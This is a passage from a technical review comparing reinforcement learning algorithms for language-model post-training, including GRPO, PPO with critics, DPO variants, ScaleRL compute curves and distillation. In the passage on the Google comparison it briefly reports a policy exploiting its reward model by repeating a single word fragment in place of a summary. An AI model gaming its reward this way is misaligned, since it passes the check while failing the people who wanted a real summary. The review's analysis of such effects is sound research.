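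Distillation also works badly when the two models are too different. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how many of the most likely next tokens the teacher and student share, and notes that the teacher's signal is harder to use where they share few. Long answers make this worse. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that guidance weakens as the student's text gets longer, and that instability starts at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones.

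Di and colleagues also show that when several teachers score the same prompt, minimising the average reverse KL produces a normalised geometric mean of their distributions. Suppose there are two possible answers. If one teacher gives the right answer 99% and another gives it 50%, the combined probability is 91%, better than the plain average of 75%. But if one gives it 90% and the other 0.1%, the result is 9%, against a plain average of 45%. Sending each prompt to a single specialist avoids this, provided the prompt clearly belongs to one area.

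Distillation's largest limitation is that somebody has to train the teacher. DeepSeek trained its specialists with GRPO, so distillation passed on what a policy gradient had found and did not solve the original credit-assignment problem. Self-distillation tries to avoid this by using one model as both teacher and student and showing the teacher the correct solution. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, put the memory saving at 40–60% compared with a separate teacher. They also cite work in which a model trained this way expressed less uncertainty and did worse on unfamiliar problems. Self-distillation also needs a known solution, which the hardest tasks don't have.

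### What would vindicate critics

None of these experiments tests a well-trained critic on the kind of task where it should help most. A convincing test would train a large model on reliably checked tasks of perhaps hundreds of turns, once with a critic prepared as in VAPO and once with a group baseline. Both methods would get several seeds and equal tuning effort and processor-hours. The critic's pretraining would count towards its processor-hours, and the group-baseline method could use the memory saved by not having a critic to run more attempts at once.

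The run with the critic would have to solve clearly more held-out tasks for that budget. A third run with the same critic at $\lambda = 1$ would show whether the critic helps by providing a better baseline or by assigning credit. If it did as well as the run with a lower $\lambda$, the benefit would come from the better baseline, and a noise-reduction method that takes less compute might replace the critic. If the run with the lower $\lambda$ did clearly better, that would mean the critic's forecasts are good enough to assign credit, as defenders of value functions have claimed.

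## Does the algorithm change the result when everything else is held equal?

The explanations differ most in what they predict would happen if a laboratory changed only the algorithm. If fine-tuning a pretrained model is an easier problem, PPO's extra parts should not improve results. If results depend mainly on engineering, tuning should matter more than the choice of method. If the reward and the data limit performance, different algorithms should reach the same level, some sooner than others. If critics are still useful, PPO with a good critic should perform best.

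Researchers have published several large comparisons since 2025. Some compare families of algorithms, such as policy gradients and Q-learning, while others compare variants within a family, such as GRPO with and without clipping. In both kinds, part of the difference in results may come from how well the researchers tuned each method. Only one of these comparisons used rewards learned from human preferences.

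### Between families

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with seventeen algorithms on two human-preference tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They did more than 3,500 training runs. Two judge models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, then compared the best model from each algorithm with the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives win rates in per cent, so 50 means no improvement.

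| Algorithm | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | 65 | 63 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 | 66 | 64 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 | 60 | 62 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Policy iteration | 48 | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 | 32 | 36 |

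The test used 200 prompts, so the standard error of a difference between two win rates is nearly 5 points. On summaries, GRPO's 6-point lead over REINFORCE with a baseline could be chance, and it disappears with the smaller judge. PPO's deficit is less likely to be chance. With the larger judge, PPO trails REINFORCE with a baseline by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue, and the average of these two gaps is about three times its standard error.

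Spangher and colleagues put the larger judge's accuracy at 70%. If it picked the worse answer at random on 30% of prompts, even a model that was always better would win only 70% of the time on average, and measured differences between algorithms would be only 40% as large as the real ones. GRPO won 75% of the time, which suggests that the errors are not random. The judge may be more accurate when one answer is clearly better, or it may share a bias with the reward model, such as one towards longer answers. Policies could also exploit the reward models. One answered a request for a summary by repeating a single word fragment to the end.

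The deep Q-network made the model worse on both tasks, and policy iteration, another value-based method, did not improve it. This is the closest thing to a test on human preferences of the methods that were popular in 2016. They performed poorly, but they received little tuning.

Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of 27 combinations, made up of three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of one setting specific to that algorithm. For GRPO, that setting was the number of answers per prompt, which directly affects the quality of its baseline. For PPO, it was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. (A temperature of 2 turns a 90–10 choice between two tokens into 75–25.) The search didn't vary PPO's clipping range, its $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate or the number of updates per batch. Trying three values of each of those as well would have taken 2,187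 combinations. An equal small budget therefore favours methods that need little tuning. This makes the test fair for a team that wants something to work at the first attempt, but it is a poor measure of what PPO can do.

The comparison doesn't isolate the critic either. The paper describes the baseline in its REINFORCE variant as typically the expected value of the state, which is what a critic estimates. If the researchers implemented it that way, one of the best methods in the table also had a critic, used only to reduce noise. The version of DPO in the comparison collected new preferences during training, so its high score doesn't show that stored preference pairs are enough.

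Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) varies the batch size while comparing them on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long command-line tasks. Its PPO uses VAPO's settings for $\lambda$. The paper compared GRPO with three versions of PPO on three versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led in four of the nine combinations, PPO led in three, and two were ties. GRPO often trailed with small batches and overtook PPO as the batch size increased. This fits the general rule that a critic helps most when samples are scarce.

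Training on freshly generated answers can also change the result, at least for a small model on the task it was trained for. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used one codebase to train Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with eight methods. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% before training. A token-level version of GRPO raised its score to 58.0%, supervised fine-tuning to 54.4% and DPO to 49.1%. On a harder mathematics benchmark, however, these three trained models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%.

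Li ran no online reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters because each run needed two processors instead of one. The comparison at 7 billion parameters, where the rankings reversed, therefore covers only supervised fine-tuning and offline preference methods. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, rose from last place to first with 85.8%, while supervised fine-tuning fell to last with 76.4%.

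Most of that gap comes from formatting. Those figures use strict marking, which requires the answer in a set form. More flexible marking lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to 80.9% and raises the score for supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points to 80.3%.

Comparisons between algorithm families show that Q-learning performs badly on language models when it has had little tuning, and that PPO performs worse than simpler policy-gradient methods when its critic is untuned. VAPO, a version of PPO with a tuned critic, outperforms DAPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which suggests that tuning the critic can remove PPO's disadvantage.

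### Ceiling and efficiency

If researchers stop every run at the same point, they can't tell whether an algorithm leads because it will produce a better model in the end or because it learns faster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to measure the two separately. Their project, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics with checkable answers, and produced a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

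$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ together describe efficiency.

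An efficient method can have a low ceiling. The table uses the fitted values for ScaleRL with two batch sizes and assumes a starting pass rate of 0.30. With batches of 768 answers, $A$ is 0.610, $B$ is 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,542. With batches of 2,048, $A$ is 0.645, $B$ is 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,909.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- |
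| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A team that ran the comparison for 16,000 hours would choose the smaller batch, which would be the wrong choice for a 100,000-hour run.

The fits were reliable for stable recipes. Three separate runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by no more than 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

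The measurements use held-out problems from the training dataset, and a higher pass rate on these doesn't always come with higher scores on outside benchmarks. In runs with smaller batches, the pass rate kept rising after the benchmark scores had stopped improving.

### Why one change can look both vital and useless

Khatri and colleagues first tested their main design choices by adding each one separately to a base recipe, roughly GRPO with DAPO's uneven clipping limits and no KL penalty. Switching to the loss from CISPO or GSPO raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

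The study then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The runs' performance ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another, including those of the run with DAPO's loss and the run without the 32-bit output layer.

Both results can be true if the two changes address the same problem, the mismatch between the generating and training software. A 32-bit output layer reduces the mismatch, and CISPO's loss is less sensitive to it than DAPO's because CISPO never drops a token entirely. Adding either change to a recipe with neither would then help a lot, but removing one from a recipe with both would do little harm.

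Khatri and colleagues say that the precision fix brings large gains with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, which supports part of this account. They removed each change from ScaleRL separately but not both together, which would have been the direct test. However, they found that the precision fix still improved the full recipe on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, a type prone to mismatch.

The 0.52 is also uncertain because it comes from fitting three parameters to about 15 points. Early-stage runs typically lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, the fit ignores the first 1,500, and evaluations took place every 100 steps. The base recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of its answers ran past the length limit. The low ceiling may therefore reflect a failing run rather than a limit of the algorithm.

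In the full recipe, the choice of loss mainly affected speed. When the researchers refitted the curves with a common ceiling, $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO's loss and 1.77 with DAPO's. If both curves had the same midpoint, CISPO would reach 90% of its eventual gain with 14% less compute. That saving is worthwhile in a run that costs millions of dollars, but it wouldn't make the final model better.

Other changes raised the ceiling further. Allowing outputs of about 32,000 tokens raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and the larger mixture-of-experts model raised it to 0.710. These results partly fit the view that the reward and data set a limit that algorithms share. Several variants did share a limit, but longer outputs and a larger model raised it without any change to the reward or data.

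The ScaleRL paper tested no recipes with a critic. It compared ScaleRL with versions of DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1, and mentioned VAPO only as earlier work. One option is called "PPO-off-policy", but the name refers to a schedule that alternates between generating a large batch of answers and making several updates on it. The common ceiling was therefore found only for policy-gradient methods without critics, trained on mathematics problems with checked answers.

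### Between variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems, with no human judgements. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%, compared with 53.9% for the best variant, ORPO, and 38.2% for the worst, SimPO. After a statistical correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

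Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point, but the experiment can't support such a precise estimate. The five runs of ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. An equally noisy variant would have to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013, which would normally count as significant but missed the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right if a four-point difference fails the test. The experiment didn't prove that any variant was an improvement, but it could easily have missed a useful one.

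The estimate of the noise is also doubtful. In a separate set of three runs, ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, and with noise that small ORPO's lead would easily have passed the test. Li found a bug that made runs with different seeds process the data in the same order, and repeated some experiments after fixing it. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, yet the paper reports accuracies that vary between seeds for every variant.

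Each variant ran with default settings, which may have been poor for SimPO. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO, but unlike DPO, SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length before multiplying by $\beta$. For 100-token answers, the same difference in log-probability therefore gave a preference signal about a hundredth as strong in SimPO's loss as in DPO's.

### Between variants of GRPO

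Some parts of GRPO matter more than others. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

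| Version | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without the ratio or clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO with only positive advantages | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| REINFORCE on the raw reward | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Without the group baseline, REINFORCE did worse than GRPO on all three models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended below its starting level. The version that ignored below-average answers collapsed on the smallest model within 20 steps, as its answers shrank to almost nothing. These results support keeping a baseline and learning from below-average answers. In the Search-R1 study, however, REINFORCE matched GRPO, apparently without a baseline. Perhaps training is less likely to fail when the correct answer is only two or three words long.

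Removing clipping and the importance ratio did no harm. With four further benchmarks included, the simplified version beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. Even if all the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The paper's list of GRPO settings omits the clipping range and the number of updates per batch. If there was only one update per batch, the two versions compute the same gradient, and the 17 wins reflect only noise between runs.

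*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested techniques separately on pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems whose answers were checked, at three levels of difficulty. Most techniques helped only in some settings. Giving every token equal weight helped the pretrained models but did little for the tuned ones. Raising the upper clipping limit improved exploration in the tuned models. Dropping the division by the standard deviation helped when the problems were easy and most rewards were the same. The tuned models gained only about 2% from further training, which left little room for any technique to make a difference.

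The Lite PPO recipe subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and weights all tokens equally. Despite its name, it has no critic. It scored higher on average than GRPO and DAPO across six mathematics benchmarks. Its normalisation is essentially the same as in the second version of REINFORCE++, so its success comes from combining existing parts.

Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found similar performance whether they normalised by group, by batch or not at all. Both findings could be right if normalisation mainly affects how fast a model learns. Liu and colleagues used far less compute, so they could have measured a lead that disappears with further training.

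Most differences between variants either are too small for these experiments to measure or affect speed more than the final result. The exceptions are changes that remove the baseline or the failed answers, and settings in which one variant becomes unstable.

### Between tuned and untuned versions

The same algorithm can be the best in one study and the worst in another. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO's loss for ScaleRL. In Li's experiments, CISPO reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 19.6% to 0.15% for the smallest model and from 31.2% to 5.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

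Li kept the importance weights between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues set no lower limit and tried upper limits of 4, 5 and 8, which all gave about the same result. Narrow limits alone are unlikely to have caused the collapse, because CISPO still learns from a token whose weight has reached the limit. Li reports that 73–85% of the ratios fell outside the limits and that the KL divergence stopped being a valid number. Ratios on freshly generated answers should start close to 1, so this looks like a software fault or a run that had already broken down. Li labels the failures pathological, and they are not evidence that CISPO is a bad algorithm.

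GSPO's ranking also reversed between studies. It scored 18 points below token-level GRPO in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs, but Khatri and colleagues found it much better than DAPO's loss and almost as good as CISPO's. Clipping limits on the scale used in the original GSPO paper had worked poorly for them, so they made the limits about ten times wider. Even then, several GSPO runs diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one.

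DAPO's upper clipping limit affected the performance ceiling as well as the speed of learning. As Khatri and colleagues raised the limit, the ceiling rose to a maximum and then fell. A well-tuned DAPO might therefore reach the same ceiling as CISPO. But a team that compared CISPO with a badly tuned DAPO could see a difference that grows with compute and reasonably conclude that CISPO is the better algorithm.

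The main evidence against elaborate tuning comes from *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025, Tsinghua University). It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with checked answers, using standard GRPO with DAPO's raised upper clipping limit and the same fixed settings for both. The models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks. The best competing models built from the same starting points, ProRL-V2 and QuestA, averaged 53.1% and 63.8% respectively after training with several stages, schedules or specially prepared hints.

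The JustRL paper compared its models with ones that other groups had published, so the data, rewards and length limits differed as well as the algorithm. One of those models, ProRL-V2, was trained further from a model already trained on a mix of reasoning tasks, which puts it at a disadvantage in a purely mathematical test. The claim that JustRL needed half as much compute as ProRL-V2 rests on an estimate that ProRL-V2's filter discarded half of the generated answers. If the filter discarded none, the two used the same amount of compute.

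The settings also reflected earlier tuning. He and colleagues took them from common practice, and the clipping limits, training problems and checker all came from DAPO. The result shows that good settings, once someone has found them, can carry over from one small model to another.

The controlled experiments by He and colleagues are more informative. Adding DAPO's penalty for very long answers lowered the accuracy reached on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%. Also adding a more lenient checker, meant to stop correct answers from being marked wrong, lowered it to 45%. Both changes made the policy much less varied. DAPO's developers had found the length penalty helpful, so even a well-tested technique can reduce accuracy in a slightly different recipe. He and colleagues ran only one experiment for each addition, however, and the lenient checker changed the reward, not the algorithm.

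Of the three differences, the one between tuned and untuned versions has produced the largest effects, such as the collapse of VAPO's score without critic pretraining and the gap between basic and tuned PPO on programming. These are partly extreme cases, because a failed run always looks far worse than a successful one. But the effects are large enough to reverse almost any ranking of algorithms, including the Google study's low ranking of PPO.

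### The missing comparison for human feedback

Nearly all the large-scale evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers. For rewards learned from human preferences, Spangher and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters, and Ahmadian and colleagues used models of about 7 billion. Both groups used other language models to judge the results and did little tuning of PPO. No published study compares a carefully tuned critic with a group baseline using the same large model and the same human-preference reward model, with people judging the answers as compute increases.

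The curves from ScaleRL would need changes before they could be used to compare algorithms trained against a reward model. They model performance as rising towards a ceiling and staying there, whereas over-optimising a reward model eventually makes the answers worse. The comparison would need to cover how good each algorithm's answers are at their best and how much compute it takes to reach that point. Comparing at one fixed number of steps could measure one algorithm before its peak and another after it.

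Measuring this with human judges would be expensive. If judges prefer one algorithm's answers 52% of the time, the lead over an even split reaches two standard errors only after 2,500 judgements. Repeating that comparison at six points in training for each of three pairs of runs would take 45,000 judgements.
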